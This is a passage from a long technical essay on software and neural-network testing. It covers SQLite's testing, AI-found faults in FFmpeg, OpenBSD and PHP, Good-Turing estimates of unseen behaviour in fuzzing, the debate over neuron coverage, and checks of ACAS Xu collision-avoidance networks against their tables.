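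SQLite's developers also run their tests with and without the engine's time-saving shortcuts and check that the answers agree, a simple form of metamorphic testing. This can catch a mistake like the one with NULL, but only if some test contains a query that triggers it. The developers note that most of the bugs Rigger found are obscure cases involving conversions between data types, and that many were in features they had not yet released. PostgreSQL had only one confirmed missing-row bug. Rigger and Su attribute this largely to its stricter dialect, which converts few values automatically, but they had also spent most of their effort on SQLite.

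### A column numbered −1

In October 2024, an AI agent called Big Sleep found a different kind of fault in a development version of SQLite. Project Zero, the Google security team that built the agent with Google DeepMind, reported the fault to the developers, who fixed it the same day (Google Project Zero, 2024).

SQLite numbers the columns of a table from 0 and reserves −1 for the rowid, an internal number that identifies each row. One function used the column number to calculate a position in a short list, and the programmer assumed that the result would be 0, 1 or 2. A single short query asking for a particular rowid made the result −2, and the program wrote to memory outside the list.

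The author had written the assumption into the code as an assertion, a check that stops the program if a condition is false. SQLite contains more than 6,700 assertions. The developers switch them off in the released version because they make SQLite run about three times slower.

Gaps in the test set-ups partly explain why testing missed the fault. The function is in an extension, and the 100% coverage figure applies only to SQLite's core. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, tested SQLite without this extension, and another set-up used an older version of the function without the fault. But Project Zero then fuzzed the right program for 150 processor-hours, starting from examples that contained the necessary keywords, and still did not find the fault.

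The fuzzer in that experiment was American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michal Zalewski released in 2014. AFL records the path that each input takes through the program. If an input takes a new path, AFL keeps it and mutates it further, so it can gradually reach code that random inputs would hardly ever reach. A query for a rowid probably takes much the same path as a query for an ordinary column until it fails, so the recorded paths would not guide AFL toward the bug. Project Zero concluded that coverage was not a reliable guide to this fault. The team also thought that a fuzzer built specially for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as its agent.

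A fault that depends on the size of an input can last even longer. Trail of Bits' *Stranger Strings* (2022) describes one in SQLite's text-formatting functions that lasted from October 2000 to July 2022. Only extremely long text triggered it. Rigger and Su had left SQLite's main formatting function out of their tests because imitating it would have taken too much work.

### Why full coverage and fuzzing conflict

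A cautious programmer might have added a branch to reject any column number outside the expected range. If such a number can never arrive, no test can take that branch, and coverage stays below 100%. Requiring full coverage therefore gives programmers a reason to leave out such checks, even though they protect a program from the strange inputs that fuzzers generate.

In the experience of SQLite's developers, code with full MC/DC tends to be more vulnerable to fuzzing, and code that stands up well to fuzzing tends to have much less than full MC/DC. They find MC/DC good for making code robust in normal use and fuzzing good for making it robust against attack.

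SQLite's developers compromise by marking defensive conditions as ALWAYS true or NEVER true. The checks stay in the released program, and in most test runs an unexpected value triggers an error. When measuring coverage, the developers replace the marked conditions with constants so that they aren't counted. SQLite's 100% coverage figure therefore includes only the branches that its developers believe can go both ways. They now spend most of their testing time on fuzzing, but they still value full coverage because it lets them fix the bugs that fuzzers find with little risk of breaking something else.

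### Five million runs of one line

FFmpeg, a library that decodes video for most browsers and streaming services, has also been fuzzed for years. By January 2014, Google had been fuzzing it continuously for two years on up to 2,000 processor cores (Google, 2014). In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old fault in FFmpeg. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times.

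Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, explain the cause. The video format H.264 divides each frame into slices, and each slice consists of small blocks of pixels. When FFmpeg smooths the edge of a block, it needs to know if the neighbouring block belongs to the same slice. It looks this up in a table that holds a slice number for every block. The entries can hold numbers from 0 to 65,535, and FFmpeg first sets them all to 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". (In 16 bits, this is also how a computer stores −1.)

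The slice counter has no such limit. If a frame has 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last is number 65,535, which is also the value that means "no slice". A block in that slice can match an entry for a neighbour that doesn't exist, so FFmpeg treats the neighbour as real and writes outside its memory.

Fuzzers usually start from real video files, which have only a handful of slices per frame, and change them at random. These changes are very unlikely to turn a frame with four slices into one with 65,536, so most of the five million runs probably tested the line with small slice numbers. If the testing tools had instead chosen the number of slices evenly between 1 and 65,536, about 76 of the runs would have used 65,536, the number that triggers the bug.

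The reserved value dates from 2003, but it became dangerous only when programmers restructured the code in 2010. FPRSA-R had likewise lost its protection in a rewrite. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that FFmpeg thanked Anthropic for sending working patches.

Carlini and colleagues also describe a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Computers that exchange data over the internet number the bytes they send, and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the ranges still missing. Its code checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but did not check the start. This was usually harmless on its own, because a report that bytes −5 to 10 have arrived has the same effect as one for bytes 1 to 10.

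The numbers have 32 bits and start again from 0 after about 4.3 billion. To decide which of two numbers comes first, OpenBSD subtracts one from the other and checks the sign of the result. This works as long as the two are less than 2³¹ (half the full range) apart, which real ones always are.

A small version with only 16 numbers, 0 to 15, shows what happens otherwise. Differences run from −8 to 7. The number 11 counts as later than 6, because 11 − 6 = 5. But 11 − 2 = 9 is too large to store and wraps round to −7, so 11 also counts as earlier than 2. If a gap begins at byte 2 and the highest byte reported so far is 6, a range starting at 11 appears to start both before the gap and after the highest byte.

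OpenBSD's code assumed this was impossible. The code deletes a gap from its list when a range starts before the gap and covers it. It adds a new gap at the end of the list when a range starts after the highest reported byte. If both happen and the list had only one gap, the code has nothing left to attach the new gap to, and the machine crashes.

### What AI code review found in 2026

The FFmpeg and OpenBSD faults were among thousands that Carlini and colleagues rated as high or critical severity. Human experts had checked 198 of the reports by April 2026 and matched the model's severity rating exactly in 89% of them. The team also ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand projects that OSS-Fuzz covers. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two mildest of five severity levels, or about one for every 12 entry points. Two earlier Anthropic models had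 each reached the mildest level 150 to 175 times and the next level about 100 times. Such counts are a lower limit on the number of faults in the code, since a better model found so many more in the same kind of code.

A project that has just had such a review can still contain flaws. Daily Security Review's *AI Agent Finds 21 FFmpeg Zero-Days Including Unauthenticated RCE* reports that a later AI review of FFmpeg by depthfirst found 21 flaws in 1.5 million lines of code and cost about $1,000.

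In October 2026, PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, needed emergency fixes for two critical flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), PHP jumps to its clean-up code when it runs out of memory, even if it is in the middle of building a data structure. The clean-up code then treats the unfinished structure as complete. The next web request can also use such unfinished structures as if they were valid, according to OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026). Running out of memory and building a data structure are both ordinary events, but they cause trouble when they happen at the same time. SQLite's developers deliberately create this timing in tests by making each memory request fail in turn.

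Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that the affected versions go back more than ten years. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that researchers had raised the possibility of such a weakness as early as 2004 but could not reproduce it. PHP's maintainers had known of the issue for two years and had not considered it urgent. AI found the bug with human help. According to a security consultant in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, a person had decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004.

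Nobody knows how many such faults remain in old code. Teams at the companies Calif and Wiz independently found the PHP flaws within three weeks of each other in August. If separate teams regularly found the same faults, that would suggest few were left, but the 21 further flaws in FFmpeg suggest otherwise. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* quotes the security expert Jake Williams, who expects more old bugs to surface but thinks "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit."

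How often a program fails depends on which inputs it receives as well as how many faults it has. Ordinary traffic could not trigger the OpenBSD fault, because real byte numbers never lie that far apart, but anyone could have written the query that triggered the SQLite fault with NULL in normal use. Mature hand-written code evidently holds many more edge-case faults than its years of good service suggest, but many of them need inputs that normal use rarely or never produces. The OpenBSD fault also qualifies Marcus's confidence in explicit rules. OpenBSD's rule for comparing numbers is exact within the range its programmers had in mind and wrong outside it, and the program gave no warning when an input fell outside that range.

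### Estimating what is still unseen

When a fuzzer has run for days without a crash, its users have to decide whether to continue. The *Good-Turing estimate* gives them the approximate chance that the next test will show something new. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts how Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised it while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher.

Suppose a tester runs a million random tests and notes which path each one takes through the program. If 20 paths occurred exactly once, the estimated chance that the next test takes a new path is 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000. In general, with n tests and f₁ behaviours seen exactly once, the estimate is

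f₁ / n

To see why, we can pick one of the million tests at random and pretend it came last. It would have shown something new only if no other test took the same path, which is true only of the 20, so the chance is 20 in a million. The real next test follows a million tests instead of 999,999, so its chance is almost the same.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought this and related methods into software testing from ecology, where biologists use them to estimate how many species remain undiscovered. Each test input corresponds to an animal, and each path to a species. A path that ends in a crash counts as a separate species, so the chance of finding a new species is an upper limit on the chance of a first crash.

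Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, which gives an estimated chance of 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate fell to about 8 in 10 million. AFL found no crash in the week-long experiment.

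A related formula estimates the number of paths still missing as about f₁² / (2 f₂), where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. After 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them seen exactly once and 70 exactly twice, so the formula gives 447² / 140, or about 1,430 more. After 24 hours it gives only about 110 more, for a total of roughly 5,200. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the 12-hour estimate was probably too high and the 24-hour one was too low.

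After 24 hours, the rule of three would put a much lower limit on the chance of a crash, about 2.4 in 100 million, if the tests were independent. But this limit covers only failures the test oracle would have caught. The Good-Turing estimate also includes unexplored paths on which the program would return a wrong answer without crashing.

The estimate assumes that every test comes from the same random source, but AFL builds new inputs from earlier successes. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimators substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers. A tester who trusts them may end a campaign that would have to run many times longer to reach the intended level of risk.

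The estimate can also be far too high if testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the 100th test enters a rarely used part of a program and runs about a thousand pieces of code for the first time. The number of pieces seen exactly once rises from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 tests gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that run at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. In trials on real programs, their method's median error was one-fifth that of the standard method.

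Even a perfect estimate would apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate and behaviours the tester can tell apart. A missing row in a query result does not count as new behaviour if the program took a path already seen in testing. The chance that a fuzzer's next file would contain a frame with 65,536 slices was tiny, so a low estimate for FFmpeg could have been correct even though the fault was still there.

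A fuzzer's inputs also differ from the operational profile, so its estimate does not show how often users will meet something new. To estimate that, the tester needs a record of real inputs. Suppose 3,000 of the 3 million flight plans NATS handles in a year each had a unique combination of attributes. The chance that the next plan had a new combination would then be about one in 1,000, provided the mix of traffic stayed the same.

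## Neuron coverage: an attempt to measure how fully a network has been tested

Branch coverage shows which parts of a hand-written program no test has reached, but it shows almost nothing about a neural network. The fitted line that calculates a safe speed from a road's grip takes one line of code, so a single test on a dry road runs all of it, even though the result is wrong on ice. A large network also performs the same multiplications and additions for nearly every input. Its decisions depend on its parameters, which code coverage does not measure.

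Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron is one of the network's arithmetic units. It combines numbers from the layer before it into one output, called its activation, and passes that on. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = neurons that some test pushes above the threshold / all neurons

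Suppose a small network has four neurons, which happen to respond to wheels, the colour red, noses and hats. With a threshold of 0.5, three test pictures cover three of them:

| Test picture | Wheel | Red | Nose | Hat | Covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2 of 4 |
| Face | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 of 4 |
| Blue car | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 of 4 |

The coverage is 75%. With the same pictures and network, the tester can change this figure by changing the threshold. If the threshold is lowered to 0.25, the face also counts for the hat neuron and coverage rises to 100%. At 0.85, coverage falls to 50%.

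In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, one randomly picked input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Even 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons, depending on the network. Neuron coverage could therefore still rise after code coverage had reached its maximum.

Pei and colleagues use a clown to illustrate the danger of low coverage. A network might mistake a face with a red nose for a car, and random tests would rarely include such a face. But adding the clown to the tests above would not raise neuron coverage, because the red car has already covered "red" and the face has covered "nose".

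### Searching for inputs on which networks disagree

DeepXplore is also the name of a tool that looks for errors without anyone having to label the inputs. It uses several networks that do the same job as each other's test oracle, much as SQLite's developers compare its answers with those of other database engines. The search starts from an input on which the networks agree, such as a photograph that three of them label "car". The tool picks one network at random and changes the pixels in small steps to increase

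p₁ + p₂ − λ₁p₃ + λ₂a

Here p₃ is the probability that the chosen network assigns to "car", p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the other two, and *a* is the activation of a neuron that no test has covered yet. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the goals. The tool uses calculus to find how each pixel affects this total, and therefore which way to change the pixel. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the parameters instead of the input.

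Pei and colleagues restricted the changes to keep the inputs plausible. The tool could make a picture lighter or darker, or cover parts of it with black rectangles to simulate dirt on the lens. In Android malware, it could add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components but could not remove any, so the malware would still work.

DeepXplore, a testing tool, found thousands of errors in 15 networks, three for each of five datasets, using 2,000 starting inputs per network. On a laptop, it found each error within a second on average. One driving network correctly steered left on a bend, but steered right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. Retraining networks on the inputs the tool generated improved their accuracy by up to 3%.

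An error that all the networks share goes unnoticed, and Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that such errors are common even among programs written separately. The results also don't show that coverage helped, because the search was looking for disagreement between the networks at the same time. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) makes this objection to the early studies in general. Li, Ma and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout the space that coverage measures divide up, and concluded that the studies had probably found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs rather than because their coverage was high.

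### Finer measures

Later measures record more than whether a neuron has passed one threshold:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Sections of each neuron's training range that some test reaches |
| Boundary coverage | Activations above or below anything seen in training |
| Top-k coverage | Neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for some test |
| Combination coverage | On/off settings of groups of neurons in one layer |
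| Sign-sign coverage | Pairs in adjacent layers where a sign change in one neuron alone flips the sign of the other |
| Cluster coverage | Clearly different patterns of activation across a layer |
| Surprise coverage | Bands of distance from the activations that training inputs produce |

Suppose the wheel neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 0.9 in training and the tester divides that range into three sections. The three test pictures produce activations in the top and bottom sections but not the middle, so k-multisection coverage for this neuron is two thirds. An activation of 0.95 would count towards boundary coverage.

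*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) explains that sign-sign coverage adapts the idea behind MC/DC. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes DeepCT, a tool for combination coverage, and TensorFuzz, a tool for cluster coverage. The clown picture would increase combination coverage because no earlier picture activates "red" and "nose" together. But a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 500,000 pairs, each with four on/off settings, and groups of three have 1.3 billion settings in all. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) left DeepCT's measure out of their study of language models because the computation it requires grows exponentially.

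Surprise coverage comes closest to measuring whether an input is unfamiliar. The tester calculates how far each input's activations are from those of the training data, divides the range between a chosen lower and upper limit into bands, and counts the bands that the tests reach.

Neural Coverage (NLC), a measure published in 2023, adds up how widely the activations in a layer vary and how strongly they vary together, without using thresholds or bands. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that such a total can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests, at +5 and −5, reduce it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still in the suite.

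NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the total, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest result for one network was 10.4% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the largest early experiment on this question. They started with two standard attacks, which change an image slightly to make a network get it wrong, and added a term that rewards spreading activation evenly over a layer's neurons. By varying the weight on this term, they produced 2,095 test suites with different neuron coverage, each containing 100 images, for eight networks that recognised digits, classified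 small photographs or steered a car.

For each combination of network, attack and one of four thresholds, the researchers calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images that the network got wrong, which gave 64 correlations. They calculated another 64 between coverage and how natural the images looked, and 64 more between coverage and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible labels. They called a correlation strong if it was 0.7 or higher.

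| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images the network gets wrong | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural appearance | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of predicted labels | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage is likely to harm fault detection. Their results better support a weaker conclusion, that coverage and fault detection are largely unrelated. Averaged over the networks, seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold gave correlations within 0.1 of zero, and the eighth gave −0.38. Both strong positive correlations came from one ten-layer network, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. With the threshold at 0, the same network and attack gave −0.67. The attacks' success rate did fall from 65% to 35% as the weight on coverage rose, but adding any second goal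 might have lowered it.

The experiment shows more clearly what happens when a tool tries to maximise coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 images of each digit that a network recognised correctly and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of the altered images "8". Eights tend to activate more neurons than other digits, so altering images until the network labels them "8" is an easy way to raise coverage. They also ran DeepXplore and the related tool DeepTest, and found that many of the generated driving scenes were completely white. The tools had kept the original steering angle as the right answer, even though a white image contains no information about where to steer.

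Other studies found similar results. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) state their finding in their title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared coverage-guided generation of adversarial examples with direct attacks that use the network's gradients. Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated and extended that work and confirmed that the direct attacks were more effective.

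### The case for keeping coverage

Even Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call neuron coverage useless. They note that programmers use code coverage even though it is also a poor predictor of how many faults a test suite will find. But low code coverage is a definite warning, because tests cannot reveal a bug in a line they never run. Low neuron coverage is a less definite one, since a neuron with an activation of 0.4 counts as uncovered at a threshold of 0.5 but still influences the next layer. Harel-Canada and colleagues also cite research on visualising networks that found neurons responding to cats, foxes and cars alike, which counts against Pei and colleagues' earlier assumption that each neuron tends to detect its own feature.

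Kim and colleagues want to improve coverage measures rather than abandon them, but they object that most studies treat adversarial examples as the faults to find. In ordinary software, a single test that reveals a bug covers less code than a broad suite that reveals none, and nobody concludes from this that coverage has failed. A good suite should include ordinary and boundary cases as well as adversarial ones. Kim and colleagues would judge coverage by the mistakes developers actually make, such as choosing unsuitable training settings, but no comprehensive collection of such faults exists yet. Their argument undermines some of the evidence against coverage but offers little evidence for it.

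Ren and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They built some test suites from thousands of different texts and others from small variations on a few texts. The coverage measures ranked the suites in the expected order of variety in 44 of 56 cases, and detected a better balance between categories in 30 of 33 cases. Testers can therefore use coverage to spot a repetitive suite.

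Coverage responds much less to errors than to new inputs. Ren and colleagues took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added altered versions that it either still got right or got wrong. For one group of models, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 points with the harmless changes and by 22.1 points with the harmful ones, so nearly all of the increase came from the texts being new. With a low threshold, the original texts already covered every neuron in the language model BERT, so a test suite reached 100% neuron coverage without including any text the model got wrong.

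The best result for coverage came when Ren and colleagues used it to guide the search for errors. Starting from 1,000 texts, they generated 10,000 variations with each method, keeping those that raised coverage as starting points for further changes:

| Method | Errors per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by strong activation (above the training range) | 1,801 |
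| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

The 15 extra errors found using neuron coverage could easily be due to chance. The three measures together found 29% more errors than random changes, which is a useful gain. But the comparison gave each method the same number of inputs rather than the same time. Calculating all three measures took over four minutes, and random testing could have tried more inputs in that time.

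As of late 2026, neuron coverage has some value as a check on the variety of test inputs and as one signal in a search for failures. None of these studies links a coverage percentage to a failure rate in use, so 90% coverage gives no reason to expect fewer failures than 70%.

### Covering the inputs instead

A tester can also list the conditions a network must handle and check whether the tests include them. With five kinds of weather, four kinds of lighting and six types of object, a driving network has 120 combinations to cover. An engineer who learns that no test shows a cyclist in fog at night knows what data to collect, which is not clear from learning that neuron 4,817 has never exceeded 0.75.

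*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) generates tests from written requirements. One requirement, based on Virginia's traffic law, is that the network must not accelerate when a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. It is deliberately weaker than the law, which calls for a longer gap, so any violation of it also violates the law. The requirement is only a partial specification, but it provides both the kind of scene to generate and the oracle for judging the network's output.

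The method has three steps:

1. Software labels the training images with terms from a fixed glossary, such as "within 10 metres" or "in the same lane".
2. An image generator trains further on the images that meet the requirement's condition.
3. The generator produces new images of that kind, and a program checks whether the network's output on each one is allowed.

This makes it possible to test a rare class on many images, even if the original data contains few examples of it. For the digits and the portraits, Mozumder and colleagues chose combinations that occur rarely in the data, for example in fewer than 1% of images. They wrote 23 requirements for four datasets, generated 1,000 images for each, and repeated this ten times. On average across the 19 requirements in the main experiment, separate classifiers classified 91.9% of the images as meeting the stated condition.

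The pass rates varied widely. Three image classifiers passed 93.7% to 99.5% of tests such as whether an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs was labeled as some kind of bird. A network for handwritten digits passed about 97% or more of the tests for five of its six requirements, but less than 90% for the sixth, which concerned very thick sevens. A driving network passed every test for two of its seven requirements and 99.7% for two more, but less than 90% for the remaining three.

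Two of those three low scores were not caused by bad driving. One requirement was to slow down for a red or yellow light. In the failures that Mozumder and colleagues inspected, the light was far down the road, so the requirement needed a distance limit. Another was to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres. About 11% of these tests failed, but all 30 failures they checked showed a vehicle closer than that, so the network was right not to accelerate. The image generator had not learned the distance properly. After they removed images with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead from its training data, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that image did not meet the condition either.

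Even a perfect score covers only pictures from this generator, whose driving pictures all derive from one simulated town. By the rule of three, 10,000 independent tests without a failure put the failure rate on the generator's pictures below about 3 in 10,000. The method also cannot test a condition that nobody has put in the glossary. Similarly, testers of flight plans would have had to think of a duplicate waypoint just beyond the UK exit in order to test for it.

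Safety guidance for networks likewise concentrates on the inputs. Aviation rules require MC/DC for the most critical hand-written code. For machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance calls for developers to define the operating conditions in detail and show that their data is complete and representative of those conditions. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for manufacturers to define the range of inputs, set safety requirements for the datasets and check the data against those requirements for as long as it is used.

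## Aircraft collision avoidance: a complete table and the networks that imitate it

Mozumder and colleagues had to write their own requirements before they could judge a driving network. For ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, tables already list the right output for about 450 million situations. Engineers have trained neural networks to imitate such tables, so a tester can check a network against its table entry by entry.

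ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories every second. "Clear of conflict" means that the aircraft can carry on as it is. The other four are turns to the left or right, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). The choice depends on seven inputs:

| Input | Values in the table |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) | 41 |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to own heading | 39 |
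| Heading of the intruder, relative to own heading | 39 |
| Own speed | 12 |
| Intruder's speed | 12 |
| Time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation | 10 |
| Previous advisory | 5 |

The first six inputs have 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 × 10 = 89,799,840 combinations, and each previous advisory has its own table of that size. Each entry holds a score for every advisory. In flight, the system rounds its measurements to the nearest entry and issues the advisory with the lowest score.

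### What people wrote and what a program calculated

Nobody filled in the entries by hand. People chose the grid of values, wrote a model of how the aircraft might move, and set costs for outcomes to avoid, such as near collisions and needless alerts. A program then calculated the entries by *dynamic programming*. For each situation s and advisory a, it works out

cost(s, a) = immediate cost + Σ P(s′) × (lowest cost available in s′)

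where s′ stands for each situation that could come next and P(s′) for its probability. The cost of a collision thus carries back to the earlier situations that could lead to it.

Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a near collision and 10 for a turn. If flying straight carries a 0.2% risk of a near collision and turning reduces it to 0.05%, the expected penalties are 20 for flying straight and 5 + 10 = 15 for turning, so turning is better. If the penalty for a turn were 20, flying straight would be better. Which advisory counts as right therefore depends on penalties that people chose.

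The tables count as hand-written software because people stated the problem and directed the tool that solved it. They give the expected output for every input, so they can be used to test any network that imitates them, but not to judge whether the model and costs behind them were good.

### Why engineers trained 45 networks

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the original calculation produced hundreds of gigabytes of data. Engineers reduced this to a table of just over 2 gigabytes, but this was still too large for existing aircraft computers, which could hold perhaps 120 megabytes. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

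Julian and colleagues first trained a single network, which took up only 2.4 megabytes. Ordinary training, which minimises the squared error of the scores, preserved only 72% to 74% of the turn advisories. The best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can swap them. The team then penalised errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or the others look better. This raised agreement on turns to between 90% and 94%.

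But the network was 50 times slower than the table, and the system may need hundreds of evaluations a second when many aircraft are nearby. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical separation times and five previous advisories. Only one network runs in each situation, which made the system slightly faster than the table. In the version that other researchers study, each network has 300 neurons.

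### Agreement with the tables

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of these networks, one for each previous advisory, with the tables. They separated the situations where the table gives "clear of conflict" from those where it gives a turn:

| Network | Agreement where no manoeuvre is necessary | Agreement where a turn is necessary |
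|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 57.4% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 68.5% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 59.9% |

Most of this disagreement would not show in an overall figure, as in the earlier example of a rare class that barely affects the average. Suppose 90% of situations need no manoeuvre. Network 1 would then agree with the table in 0.9 × 97.8% + 0.1 × 57.4%, or about 93.7% of situations. A program that always answers "clear of conflict" would agree in 90% of situations, slightly more often than network 3 (89.9%), but would never avoid a collision.

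The low figures may exaggerate how badly the networks learned. Julian and colleagues trained them on a table with 120 million points, about a quarter as many as in the tables Boniol and colleagues used, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the tables. Each network also covers only one vertical separation time, and Boniol and colleagues do not say whether they tested each network only at its own time. Either problem would lower the figures most where the advisory changes from one grid point to the next, which is where the turns are.

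### From disagreement to collisions

A network that gives a strong left turn where the table gives a weak one may be just as safe. To find out, Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters with noisy sensors, letting each version of the system steer the aircraft:

| System | Near collisions per 10 million encounters | Encounters in which the advised turn changed direction |
|---|---|---|
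| Table | 1,472 | 2.7% |
| First set of 45 networks | 1,846 | 4.8% |
| After removing a jump from the training data | 1,564 | 4.4% |
| After also training with the designers' later adjustments | 1,451 | 3.1% |

The first set of networks had 25% more near collisions than the table. One cause was a penalty that the designers had added to keep the system from ending alerts too early. It applies if the aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other on their current courses, and it lowers the score of "clear of conflict" from about 0 to −15 or below, even when the other aircraft is far away. The penalty starts abruptly at the 4,000-foot threshold, and a network handles such jumps badly because it fits a continuous function. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and used a hand-written formula to add it back to the network's output.

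The system also adjusts the table's scores during flight, for example to keep a strong turn going. Once the training took these adjustments into account, the networks had 21 fewer near collisions than the table. Counts of this size vary by about 40 through chance, so the two were about equally safe on average. The networks avoided some collisions that the table did not, probably because their scores vary smoothly between grid points, whereas the table rounds to the nearest one.

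Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, looked for individual failures instead. They started from every position in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart and worked out which situations one second earlier could have led there, given the networks' advisories. They repeated this step until the aircraft were out of range of each other. They rounded the inputs to a grid to keep the search finite, then replayed any near collision on the original networks. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder flying straight at constant speed, so noise or a slow response could not have caused the near collisions.

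The search usually found a near collision within a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the intruder's direction went from −180 to +180 degrees. These numbers describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. A similar wrap-around in OpenBSD's byte numbers caused a crash.

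Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters included about 17 near collisions on average. When the vertical distance between them was changing, about one encounter in 21 million was a near collision.

Bak and Tran did not run the table on the same encounters, so their results do not show that imitation caused the failures. In at least one case, the design seems to be at fault. The aircraft turned as soon as the intruder came within the system's range of 10 nautical miles, but was flying too slowly to get out of the way. A table with the same range would probably have failed too.

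They also proved that the system is safe if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covers only a version that rounds its inputs to a grid, which makes the networks behave like a large table.

### Checking a whole region at once

Distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so nobody can test every input to a network without rounding. A *verifier* is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a property the output should have. It tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region or to find a counterexample.

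*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a verifier for networks like those of ACAS Xu. Each neuron in these networks calculates a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive (the neuron is "on") or outputs 0 otherwise (the neuron is "off"). For a given combination of on and off neurons, the network is a linear formula, which a standard technique called the simplex method can check, but 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one.

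A network with two neurons shows how a verifier can avoid trying them all. Its input x lies between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x)

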